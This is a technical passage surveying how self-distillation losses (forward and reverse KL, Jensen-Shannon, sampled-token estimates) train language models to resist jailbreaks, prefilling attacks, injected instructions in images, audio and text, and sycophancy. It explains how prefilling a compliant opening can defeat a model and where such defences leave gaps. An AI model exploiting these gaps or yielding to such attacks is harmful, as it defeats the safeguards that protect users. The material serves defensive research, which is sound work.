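$$r(w) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid w)\, r(wv)$$

So the recovery probability depends only on the model's predictions at $w$ and at continuations of $w$. Suppose $w$ is a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", and neither $w$ nor any continuation of it occurs in the training data. Suppose also that two models are identical except after $w$, where the first always refuses and the second always completes the harmful answer. Their recovery probabilities are 1 and 0, but their training losses are equal because the loss doesn't involve any prefix where they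 differ.

Ordinary tests might not distinguish them either. If both models produce this opening in one response out of a thousand, their overall refusal rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. But an attacker who can supply the first words of the model's answer (called prefilling) would succeed every time against the second model and never against the first.

Including compliant prefixes in the training data isn't enough. Distributional Adversarial Training, an earlier defence, also uses recorded harmful answers, but it lowers the probability of each next token in them without specifying which token should become more likely. After "Sure, here is", the model could shift probability to a word that begins a refusal, or to a different word that continues the harmful answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that both shifts can have the same loss. A soft target at the same prefix removes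 this ambiguity because it specifies a probability for every token.

Soft targets don't remove the first problem, which comes from the choice of prefixes. Recording the teacher's distributions along a fixed set of responses provides no targets for other prefixes. A prefix that the teacher writes once in a million responses is unlikely to appear in a dataset of 10,000, although unlimited sampling would eventually cover every prefix because the teacher gives each token some probability.

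Student-written responses help because they contain the compliant openings that an attack brings out. But they cover only the openings that the current student writes, and compliant ones become rare as training succeeds. In the fifth round of training one model, only one of 180 sampled responses met the criteria for the adversarial part of the loss. An attacker who prefills an opening that the student never wrote during training is again relying on behaviour that the loss didn't determine.

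The argument assumes that a model's next-token distributions at different prefixes can vary independently, as they would in a lookup table with a separate row for every prefix. But a neural network uses the same weights at every prefix, so an update made at one prefix changes the predictions at others. The propositions therefore establish what the loss determines, but they don't predict what a trained network will do.

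Sharing weights could help or hurt. A model that learns to refuse after one compliant opening may also refuse after similar ones, but a model that learns to refuse attacked prompts may start refusing harmless ones. In the team's experiments, a model trained with the earlier defence no longer refused explicitly after eight tokens of a compliant answer, so sharing weights had not been enough to prevent this. The result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since other features of the earlier defence could also be responsible.

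### What a small loss guarantees

At prefixes that the student does reach, matching comes with a bound. Let $\mathcal{K}(w)$ be the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's continuations of the prefix $w$. By the chain rule, this equals the expected sum of the per-step reverse KLs after $w$ on text that the student writes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that

$$\left| r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w) \right| \le \sqrt{\mathcal{K}(w)/2}$$

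The proof has two steps. First, sorting all possible continuations into two groups, those that end in a refusal and those that don't, cannot increase the KL divergence. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two probabilities can be for a given KL divergence.

In the two-token example, let a response count as a refusal if it ends in A. After B, the teacher refuses with probability 0.5 and the student with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.4. The reverse KL there is 0.368, so the bound is 0.43.

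The bound limits only how far the student is from the teacher. If the teacher would recover from a compliant opening just 5% of the time, so would a student that matched it perfectly. Akhondzadeh's team therefore sometimes gives the teacher an extra instruction stating that the request is harmful and that the teacher must refuse.

The bound also uses the summed difference, so a useful guarantee for a long response requires a very small difference per token. The bound guarantees that the student's recovery probability is within ten percentage points of the teacher's only if $\mathcal{K}(w)$ is at most 0.02, which is less than 0.0001 nats per token over 256 tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The team also trains only on responses judged harmful and merges all but the teacher's 100 most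 likely tokens into one group. They acknowledge that a small loss implies less because of these two choices, the averaging and the slightly outdated samples.

The multimodal paper raises a similar caveat about final answers, starting from the data-processing inequality. If one fixed rule extracts the final answer from every response, the KL between the two models' answers can't exceed the KL between their whole responses. Suppose the second token is the answer in the two-token example. The teacher answers A with probability 0.82 and the student with probability 0.42, so the forward KL between their answers is 0.338, below the 0.437 for whole responses.

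The paper's training loss doesn't meet the conditions for this guarantee. It averages over tokens instead of summing, and its prefixes come from fixed text. The extraction rule also varies with the prompt, because different prompts ask for different answer formats. If one prompt asks for the answer in a box and another asks for it after a colon, the same response can yield an answer under the first rule and none under the second, so the extracted answers can differ even when the responses match perfectly.

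For these reasons, the paper describes its per-token penalty as a practical surrogate that doesn't guarantee that the final answers agree. The paper leaves open whether reducing the penalty brings the answers closer together.

A large loss also doesn't mean that two models' answers differ. The models can give the same answer in different words, and the sum over positions counts every difference in wording.

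### Averaging over positions before comparing

Some methods average each prompt's next-token distributions over all positions of the response, then compute a single divergence between the two averages. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, introduced both this version and a position-by-position one for voice assistants, where the model must identify what a user wants and label the details of the request, such as dates and times. When they replace single words with synonyms or similar-sounding words, they compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each position and average the results. For paraphrases, they average the distributions first.

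Their reason is that a paraphrase may differ in length from the original. In their labelling task, the response contains a label for each word of the request, so the two responses can also differ in length, and position 5 of one may have no counterpart in the other.

Averaging first discards the order of the tokens. Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 at the first position and, after A, 0.1 at the second. Given the same prefixes, the student gives A a probability of 0.1 at the first position and 0.9 at the second.

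| | Probability of A, first position | Probability of A, second position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Student | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.368 at each position, out of a maximum of 0.693. The divergence between the averages is zero, even though the teacher writes AB with probability 0.81 and the student with probability 0.01.

A position-averaged loss can understate the average per-position disagreement but never overstate it, because KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are jointly convex. Averaging several pairs of distributions before comparing them can't give a larger value than comparing each pair and averaging the results. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same property to bound how sensitive an ensemble is to changes in its input, averaging over models instead of positions.

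Sadrieh also averages over positions when testing the method, although he could have compared the prompt wordings position by position, since they all share one reference response. Hejabi and colleagues likewise combine the positions of the agreed answer before computing a divergence.

Losing token order does less harm in these methods than it would in label-free training with a frozen teacher, because all three also train the model to produce a particular response, either the correct one or the one that most wordings led to. This second objective penalises a student that puts the right tokens in the wrong places. When matching the teacher is the only objective on the perturbed prompt, nothing else in the loss distinguishes AB from BA.

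## Choosing the divergence

At each position, the loss uses a formula to reduce the teacher's next-token distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$ to one number. The chain rule applies to KL divergences, but training also works with other formulas. All the usual ones are zero when $p = q$, but in practice training doesn't reach an exact match, and the formulas differ in which of the remaining mismatches they penalize most heavily.

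### Five measures of disagreement

Forward KL, as before, weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL by the student's. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

A weighted version replaces the halves with $\beta$ and $1-\beta$:

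$$\mathrm{JS}_\beta(p,q) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m_\beta) + (1-\beta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m_\beta), \qquad m_\beta = \beta p + (1-\beta) q$$

For small $\beta$ this is roughly $\beta$ times the forward KL, and for $\beta$ near 1 it is roughly $(1-\beta)$ times the reverse KL. The formula always gives zero when $\beta$ is exactly 0 or 1, so by convention those settings mean plain forward and reverse KL, respectively. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this convention to label its experiments.

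Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$. It measures how much probability would have to move between tokens to make the distributions equal. The last measure is the sum of squared differences between the two models' logits. It first subtracts each model's mean logit, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

| | Upper limit | What makes it large | A likely teacher token that the student almost never uses | A likely student token that the teacher almost never uses |
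|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | none | missing a token the teacher uses | loss grows without limit, gradient stays strong | loss stays finite, gradient stays moderate |
| Reverse KL | none | using a token the teacher avoids | loss stays finite, gradient vanishes | loss and gradient grow without limit |
| JS | 0.693 (log 2) | large mismatches of either kind | gradient vanishes | gradient stays finite |
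| Total variation | 1 | the amount of misplaced probability | gradient vanishes | gradient stays finite |
| Squared logit difference | none | large ratios, even between tiny probabilities | loss and gradient grow without limit | loss and gradient grow without limit |

Because JS is bounded, it can be useful when a few positions show extreme disagreement. Under either KL, one such position can dominate a batch. *DRIFT* (2026), which uses distillation to train reasoning models, cites the bounded signal JS gives at each token.

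### A three-token example

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and two students have learned different things from the same teacher.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Student A has almost stopped using token 2. Student B uses both of the teacher's main tokens but gives 40% of its probability to a token that the teacher almost never writes.

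| | Student A | Student B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.571 | 0.459 | B |
| Reverse KL | 0.621 | 1.175 | A |
| JS | 0.188 | 0.143 | B |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.39 | B |
| Squared logit difference | 12.1 | 11.7 | B, narrowly |

Now let tokens 1 and 2 begin two differently worded refusals, and let token 3 begin an unsafe answer. Student A starts the unsafe answer as rarely as the teacher does, and differs from the teacher only in opening nearly all its refusals the same way. Student B starts the unsafe answer 40 times as often as the teacher. A developer worried about jailbreaks would much prefer A, but only reverse KL gives A the lower loss. Forward KL penalizes the unsafe answer so lightly here that a student could start it 81% of the time and still have the same forward KL as A, provided it split the rest between the two refusals in the teacher's proportions.

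If the tokens were different, the ranking by forward KL could be the right one. In an agent, token 1 might begin a message to the user, token 2 a tool call that the task requires, and token 3 some harmless preamble. Student A would then make the tool call in 1% of cases instead of 49% and often fail at the task, while Student B would add some unnecessary preamble. None of the five formulas includes which tokens are dangerous, so the developer has to decide which kind of error matters more.

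Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a token, or a group of tokens, to which the teacher gives a lot of probability. The names can suggest that reverse KL always drives the student towards a single mode, which is wrong. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) splits reverse KL into a term for fitting the teacher and a term for the student's own entropy:

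$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;-\; H(q)$$

The fitting term alone would be lowest for a student that always wrote token 1. The entropy term rewards spreading probability out, and the two together are lowest when $q = p$. Student A therefore represents a stage in training, or the best that some limited model can do, rather than the minimum of reverse KL.

Results from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who train with reverse KL, support this. They drew 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests from a Qwen model before training and another 100,000 after. The original model gave 99,699 distinct responses and the trained one gave 99,981. When they applied their method to a model that an earlier defence had reduced to 268 distinct responses, the number fell to 77. In these runs, reverse KL roughly preserved the teacher's variety when there was plenty, but didn't restore variety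 that the teacher lacked. They didn't run forward KL for comparison.

### When the student cannot match

The student can in principle match its teacher in an invariance pair, but it may not be able to in a compression pair, where its prompt lacks some of the teacher's text. For example, if two different guidelines in the teacher's prompt lead to different answers to the same user question, a student given only the question has to produce the same distribution in both cases.

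Suppose the probabilities of three possible next tokens are (0.899, 0.001, 0.100) under one guideline and (0.001, 0.899, 0.100) under another. If the two guidelines are equally common, forward KL is lowest at the plain average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Reverse KL is lowest at the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which is (0.19, 0.19, 0.62). A student trained with reverse KL would then mostly write token 3, which both guidelines allow but neither favours. That token could begin a sensible compromise, such as a general caution, or a vague answer that serves neither case.

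The example also shows that reverse KL doesn't always make a student more certain, since the student distribution that minimizes it here is much more spread out than either of the teacher's distributions. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that reverse KL usually lowers the student's entropy but can raise it when the gap between student and teacher is too large. In the paper's toy experiments, entropy rose only with many contexts or a very varied teacher, and in its experiments on large language models, entropy did not rise on average.

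### What the gradients do

The loss indicates how bad a student is, but its gradient determines what the next training step changes. Let $z_j$ be the student's logit for token $j$. The gradients of the two KLs are

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$$

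*ReTaCo* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation, examines what happens as the student's probability $q_j$ goes to zero. The forward gradient approaches $-p_j$, so training keeps raising a token that the teacher uses and the student has dropped. The reverse gradient approaches zero because of the factor $q_j$ in front. The JS gradient has the same factor:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JS}(p,q)}{\partial z_j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{m_j} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)\right)$$

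These are the gradients on the tokens that the two students in the example get most wrong. A negative gradient means that training raises the token's logit.

| | Student A, token 2 (missing) | Student B, token 3 (excess) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.48 | 0.39 |
| Reverse KL | −0.045 | 1.01 |
| JS | −0.017 | 0.11 |
| Total variation | −0.010 | 0.24 |

Forward KL pushes about equally hard on both errors. Reverse KL pushes more than 20 times as hard against student B's unsafe token as it does to restore student A's missing token.

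Reverse KL does not always act strongly against unsafe answers. Suppose a jailbreak makes the student comply with probability 0.99, while the teacher, reading the bare request, refuses with probability 0.99. Both KLs equal 4.50 nats, but the gradient on the refusal's logit is −0.98 for forward KL, −0.09 for reverse KL and −0.02 for JS. If the student's probability of refusing falls to 0.0001, the reverse KL gradient shrinks to about −0.001. Reverse KL works best against an unsafe token when the student also gives other tokens substantial probability, which it may not do at the first position in a successful jailbreak.

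A weak gradient doesn't necessarily stop training. Later positions in the same response also contribute to the gradient. Common optimisers, including the one Akhondzadeh's team uses, also rescale it, so a gradient that is small everywhere causes little trouble. But a position where the student is almost certain of the wrong token will still count for less than other positions in the same batch.

The gradient of total variation depends on the sign of each difference in probability, not its size, so it doesn't shrink as the two distributions approach each other, and training tends to jitter around the match. The gradient of the squared logit difference does shrink near the match, but this loss weights every token equally, however improbable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most of the loss can come from tokens that neither model would write.

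### Temperature

Raising the softmax temperature $T$ of both models above 1 gives unlikely tokens more influence on the loss. The loss is still zero only when the student matches the teacher, but the change in temperature can alter which of two imperfect students has the lower loss.

| | Forward KL, A | Forward KL, B | Reverse KL, A | Reverse KL, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 1.571 | 0.459 | 0.621 | 1.175 |
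| $T = 2$ | 0.510 | 0.248 | 0.353 | 0.380 |

At $T=2$, reverse KL still gives student A a slightly lower loss than student B. By $T=4$, B has the lower loss, at 0.109 compared with 0.117 for A. A developer who chose reverse KL because it is strict about unsafe tokens would lose that strictness by raising the temperature.

Hinton and colleagues explained that at high temperatures $T$, matching the softened distributions becomes equivalent to matching logits. Both KLs approach the squared logit difference divided by $2NT^2$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size, so the direction of the KL stops mattering. Because the gradients shrink by the same factor of $T^2$, Hinton and colleagues recommended multiplying the soft-target loss by $T^2$. They also noted that a model's very negative logits may be mostly noise, because ordinary training hardly constrains them, but that these logits might also contain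 useful information.

Changing only the teacher's temperature changes the target. A teacher at $T=0.5$ would train the student to produce a sharper distribution than the original model produces on the clean prompt, which goes beyond teaching it to ignore the added text.

### A separate choice from the prefixes

Akhondzadeh and colleagues distinguish sampling, which determines which prefixes receive feedback, from the divergence, which determines how the two distributions are matched at those prefixes. A team that computes full next-token distributions can combine any divergence with any source of prefixes.

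People confuse the two choices partly because estimates that take little compute link them. Han and colleagues use a single student-written token at each position, and the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token is, on average, the reverse KL. BCT's hard targets likewise amount to forward KL on the teacher's responses.

| | Teacher's responses | Student's responses | Labelled answers |
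|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Dhouib and colleagues; BCT, through samples | Hong and colleagues | |
| Reverse KL | | Han and colleagues; Akhondzadeh and colleagues | |
| JS | | | Qiang and colleagues |

Hong's team uses forward KL because it penalises the student for giving little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, which should preserve the alternatives that the user's task needs. Akhondzadeh's team wants the loss to concentrate on continuations that are currently likely under the student but not under the teacher. Both reasons fit how the two students in the example behave. No method in the table uses reverse KL on the teacher's responses, although Dhouib's stored probabilities would be enough to compute it.

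Much of the case for reverse KL comes from ordinary distillation. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2024) introduced generalised knowledge distillation, which trains the student on text it generates and allows a choice of divergence, including forward KL, reverse KL and weighted JS. *MiniLLM* (Gu et al., 2024) replaced forward KL with reverse KL to keep a small student from assigning too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under its larger teacher. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher does, so the choice of divergence affects which errors it makes. This argument is weaker when the student is a copy of the teacher.

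A paper's equations may also use a different divergence from its experiments. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) uses reverse KL in the equations for its self-distillation method for ease of explanation, but all its experiments use a sampled version of JS with equal weights.

### Comparisons on reasoning tasks

Several teams have compared divergences on mathematics while training the student on its own responses, and their results conflict. *CRISP* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly by distilling it into itself. With reverse KL, the model scored 95.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using 3,339 tokens per response. With forward KL, it scored 5.7% and used 29,135 tokens, close to the limit of 30,000. JS kept accuracy near the original level and shortened responses slightly less than reverse KL.

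*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also found that reverse KL did best with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, followed by JS, while forward KL collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to using forward KL on student-written prefixes, which requires the student to cover every continuation the teacher might generate after text the teacher wouldn't have written.

But that combination doesn't always fail. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports average scores over four sets of competition problems. On one model, forward KL scored 57.9%, JS 56.6% and reverse KL only 32.0%. On another, the order reversed, with forward KL at 65.8%, JS at 68.0% and reverse KL at 74.2%. JS produced by far the shortest responses on both models. *DOPD* (2026) found that JS worked better than either KL in its own setting and noted that this contradicts some earlier work.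 The best divergence therefore depends on the model and the task, and a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

Training can also mix the two KLs. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, were concerned that reverse KL makes students too certain. After they distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, only 6.8% of the student's tokens came from high-entropy distributions (at least 1 nat), compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

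They also ran a toy experiment with 80 possible tokens. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was fairly certain, and about 84 times when the teacher was uncertain. The toy student sampled only from its ten most likely tokens and learned from one token at a time, so some of this instability may come from sampling rather than from reverse KL.

Their method keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. Compared with baseline on-policy distillation, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 percentage points for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. More varied attempts tend to raise this share, so its larger gains are consistent with the added term preserving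 alternatives.

### Comparisons in invariance training

Hong and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which they trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to ignore instructions planted in audio and images, always taking prefixes from its own responses. They measured how often the model answered the user's question correctly when such instructions were present.

| | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|
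| Forward KL, full distribution | 60.1% | 54.1% |
| Reverse KL, full distribution | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Sampled token only | 53.1% | 44.1% |

Forward KL did slightly better than reverse KL, as one would predict from the team's reasoning about task-relevant alternatives. With one model and no error margins, the gaps of 1.3 and 2.8 points are only suggestive. Moving from the full distribution to a single sampled token hurt performance more than changing the KL direction did. All three versions reduced attack success to zero, so the test can't show whether forward KL leaves more probability on unsafe tokens, as it does in the three-token example.

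A comparison in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence on that point. The paper's method transfers a model's safe behaviour from languages with plenty of training data to languages with little. This resembles invariance training, since a harmful request should get the same treatment in any language. The student again wrote the responses. The figures are attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF.

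| | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.79% | 9.53% | 2.67% | 3.84% |
| JS | 10.85% | 8.02% | 2.38% | 2.62% |
| Reverse KL | 10.04% | 7.62% | 2.03% | 1.78% |

Reverse KL had the lowest rate in all four columns, and JS came second each time. This is the order the three-token example would suggest for unsafe answers. But a model that refuses more often in general would also score better here, and the comparison doesn't include each version's results on harmless requests.

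For English-language jailbreaks, Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that a matched comparison with forward KL is still needed. For injected instructions in text, Dhouib and colleagues compared self-distillation with other training methods but didn't compare divergences. For sycophancy, Han's comparison of their method with BCT changes both the direction of the KL and the source of the prefixes, so it can't show how much each contributes to the method's advantage.

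## Estimating the loss and running the training

The prompt pairs, the prefixes and the divergence define the loss, but computing it exactly takes a lot of compute and memory, because a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens produces 150,000 probabilities at every position of every response. Most teams therefore approximate the loss, and some approximations change what the student learns.

### Two training loops

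Dhouib and colleagues run the teacher before training and store what it produces:

1. Give the frozen model the clean prompt, let it write a response, and discard the response if it fails the checks.
2. At each position of the response, save the teacher's most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
3. During training, put the stored response after either the clean or the perturbed prompt and run the student over the whole text. One pass gives its next-token distribution at every position.
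4. At each position that the teacher wrote, compute the divergence between the saved distribution and the student's. Skip the prompt and the tool outputs.
5. Add up the divergences, update the student's weights, and move on to the next example.

With student responses, nobody can store the targets in advance, because the responses change as the student does. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use the following loop to defend a model against injected instructions, and Han and colleagues use essentially the same one:

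1. Have the current student write one or more responses to the perturbed prompt, and save the log-probability of each token.
2. Put the same response after the clean prompt and run the frozen teacher over it. The teacher scores the tokens but writes nothing.
3. Compare the two models' probabilities at each position.
4. Update the student, treating the response and the teacher's scores as fixed.
5. Discard the response and start again with the updated student.

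Generating a response is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, while scoring a finished response takes a single pass. In Han's sycophancy experiment, the student generated four responses to each of 14,222 prompts, or 56,888 in all. For the BCT comparison on two of the three models, the teacher generated only 4,998 responses, one for each distinct question.

### Three ways to compute the per-step loss

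The most direct method computes the divergence between the teacher's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$ at each position by summing over the full vocabulary, which gives the exact value at that prefix. At 2 bytes per probability, the teacher's distributions take up 300 MB for a response of 1,000 tokens and 3 TB for a dataset of 10,000 such responses. Teams that train on student responses don't have to store the distributions on disk, but still have to fit them in memory during the update.

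The second method keeps only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens, a set $S$, and puts everything else in one bucket. Dhouib and colleagues compute the forward KL over these $K+1$ outcomes:

$$D_K(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + p_{\text{rest}}\log\frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{q_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{rest}}$ and $q_{\text{rest}}$ are the total probabilities that the two models give to tokens outside $S$. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the same construction for reverse KL. With $K = 100$ and 4 bytes for each token's index, 1,000 positions take 0.6 MB instead of 300 MB. Dhouib's team uses $K = 256$, which takes about 1.5 MB.

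Merging tokens into the bucket can only lower the KL loss. In forward KL, it lowers the loss by $p_{\text{rest}}$ times the divergence between the two models within the bucket. Dhouib's team reports that $p_{\text{rest}}$ is usually around 0.00001, so the error is negligible. In reverse KL, the multiplier is $q_{\text{rest}}$, the student's probability for tokens outside $S$, which a successful attack can make large.

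The earlier student gives three tokens probabilities of (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) when the teacher gives them (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Suppose the third token is instead a bucket of two tokens. The teacher gives these two 0.009 and 0.001, and the student gives them 0.001 and 0.399. Combining them into a bucket lowers the forward KL only from 0.51 to 0.46, but lowers the reverse KL from 2.09 to 1.18. The student still gets a strong push to reduce the bucket's total probability, but no information about which token in the bucket has too much.

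The third method uses only the token $y$ that the student sampled. It estimates the loss as $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$, which averages to the reverse KL over the student's samples. For the three-token student, the exact reverse KL is 1.175, but a single sample gives −0.51, −0.49 or 3.69, with a standard deviation of 2.05. The estimate is negative 60% of the time, even though the reverse KL is never negative.

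| | Bias | Noise from sampling the token | Teacher data for 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | none | none | 300 MB |
| Top $K$ plus bucket | can be too low | none | 0.6 MB for $K = 100$ |
| Sampled token | none, for reverse KL | high | 2 kB |

The sampled estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution used to compute the log-probabilities. Han's team generates sycophancy responses at temperature 0.7 and many of its jailbreak responses at 1.5, so without a correction, the average is not exactly the reverse KL at temperature 1.

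### Why the sampled ratio has to be a reward

It is tempting to treat $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$ as an ordinary loss and differentiate it. But the teacher's term doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it disappears from the derivative, leaving $\nabla \log q(y)$. Gradient descent would then lower the probability of whatever token the student had just written, regardless of what the teacher thought of it. Averaged over the student's samples, even this effect vanishes:

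$$\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla\log q(v) = \nabla\sum_v q(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The training updates would be pure noise, averaging zero. If the team then made a second update on the same samples, their average would no longer be zero. The updates would push the student further from the distribution it had when it generated those samples, and the teacher would still have no influence.

The mistake is to ignore the fact that changing the weights also changes how often the student writes each token. Including this effect gives the correct gradient at a fixed prefix:

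$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\;\nabla\log q(y)\right]$$

The program computes $A = \log p(y) - \log q(y)$ for the sampled token $y$, treats $A$ as a constant, and minimizes $-A \log q(y)$. Peng's team does this by stopping the gradient through $A$. In reinforcement learning, $A$ is called an advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because each token has its own advantage, an answer that does the user's task and then obeys the injection can get positive advantages in its first half and negative ones in its second.

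In the three-token example, the correct estimate of the gradient on the third token's logit averages 1.01, which matches the exact gradient of the reverse KL. The naive derivative is 0.6 in 40% of draws and −0.4 in the other 60%, so it averages zero. The full-vocabulary and bucket methods can use ordinary differentiation because their formulas contain the student's probabilities as weights.

Han and colleagues use the sampled log-ratio at each position, multiplied by a coefficient of 1 or 2. This coefficient only rescales the gradient, since there is no other term to balance. For sycophancy, they also list a discount of 0.9. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, explain how a discount $\gamma$ can give each token some responsibility for later disagreements. With $r_t$ as the sampled log-ratio at position $t$, the gradient estimate is

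$$\hat g_\gamma = \sum_t \left(\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}\right)\nabla\log q_t(y_t)$$

At $\gamma = 0$, each token's update counts only the disagreement at its own position, as in training on fixed prefixes. At $\gamma = 1$, the estimate includes the token's effect on later prefixes, and its average is the gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses. A discount of 0.9 applied this way would give a disagreement ten tokens later 35% of its full weight and one 50 tokens later about 0.5%.

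Looking further ahead makes the estimate noisier. If every log-ratio and every gradient has a fixed maximum size, Fu's upper bound on the variance grows with the square of the response length for $\gamma = 0$ and with its fourth power for the whole-response estimate. These are worst cases, but a toy experiment showed the same tendency. A network of about 4,000 parameters, trained to move a point along a line to a target, learned to move towards the target with $\gamma = 0$ but often settled somewhere else with $\gamma = 1$.

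### Hard targets as samples of forward KL

Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses also relies on samples, but ordinary differentiation works there because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the student's weights. Let $P$ and $Q_\theta$ be the teacher's and student's distributions over whole responses. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_\theta)$$

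The first step adds the constant $\sum_y P(y) \log P(y)$ inside the derivative, which doesn't change its value. So the gradient from fine-tuning on fresh samples from the teacher equals, on average, the gradient of forward KL.

The metals question shows how noisy a single sample is. The teacher assigns tungsten a probability of 0.70 and the student assigns it 0.33, so the soft-target gradient on tungsten's logit is −0.37. With a hard target, the gradient is −0.67 when the teacher samples tungsten and +0.33 when it samples something else. The average is still −0.37, but 30% of the updates lower tungsten's logit when it should rise.

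BCT would approach soft matching with forward KL if it drew a new teacher response every time. In practice it usually reuses only a few. With one response per prompt and many passes over the data, the student can reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing that response. Han's BCT runs on jailbreaks used one response per prompt and five to nine passes. Reusing responses matters less on a large and varied dataset, because the noise from different questions partly cancels.

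Greedy targets introduce a bias that more data can't remove. Han's team generated the BCT responses for sycophancy at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token. On the metals question, the target would be tungsten every time, and training would push the student's probability for tungsten past 0.70 towards 1. Dhouib's team also generates its stored runs greedily, so its training covers few of the prefixes that the teacher could produce. But at each prefix it does cover, the soft target still includes the alternative tokens.

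A comparison of BCT with an on-policy method reflects these differences in variance and bias, as well as the differences in prefixes and KL direction already described.

Stored responses also need checking. In an early version of Han's BCT data for gpt-oss-20b, some responses had hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The software recorded the unfinished reasoning as the final answer, which taught the student to skip reasoning, and it collapsed. Removing these cases left 12,266 of the 14,222 pairs.

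### How the sampled-token signal fails

Fu and colleagues report three problems with the sampled-token method when distilling one 7-billion-parameter model into another on mathematics. The first is that most of the student's tokens received a negative advantage, so the few positive ones, which could be filler words, had a disproportionate influence.

The second problem is that the teacher may assign high probability to bad text once the student has started it. When a student fell into repeating itself, the teacher, given the same repetitive prefix, also predicted more repetition, so the student got little or no penalty. In other responses, the student kept checking an answer it had already reached. This could also happen with a self-teacher, since it is given the same prefix.

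The third is a mismatch between tokenizers. The student's tokenizer split the marker that opens the reasoning differently from the teacher's, so the teacher gave the first token a low probability even though the text was identical. A model that serves as its own teacher shouldn't have this problem.

Their main remedy is to compare the two models on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens instead of one sampled token. They rescale both distributions so that each sums to one over these tokens, then compute the reverse KL. They also use top-p sampling, which draws each token only from the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the probability, and they can exclude the mismatched special tokens from the loss.

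| | Average over five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | 36.4 |
| Sampled token, special tokens excluded | 40.7 |
| Top 32 tokens and top-p sampling | 41.7 |
| Top 32 tokens, top-p sampling, special tokens excluded | 41.5 |

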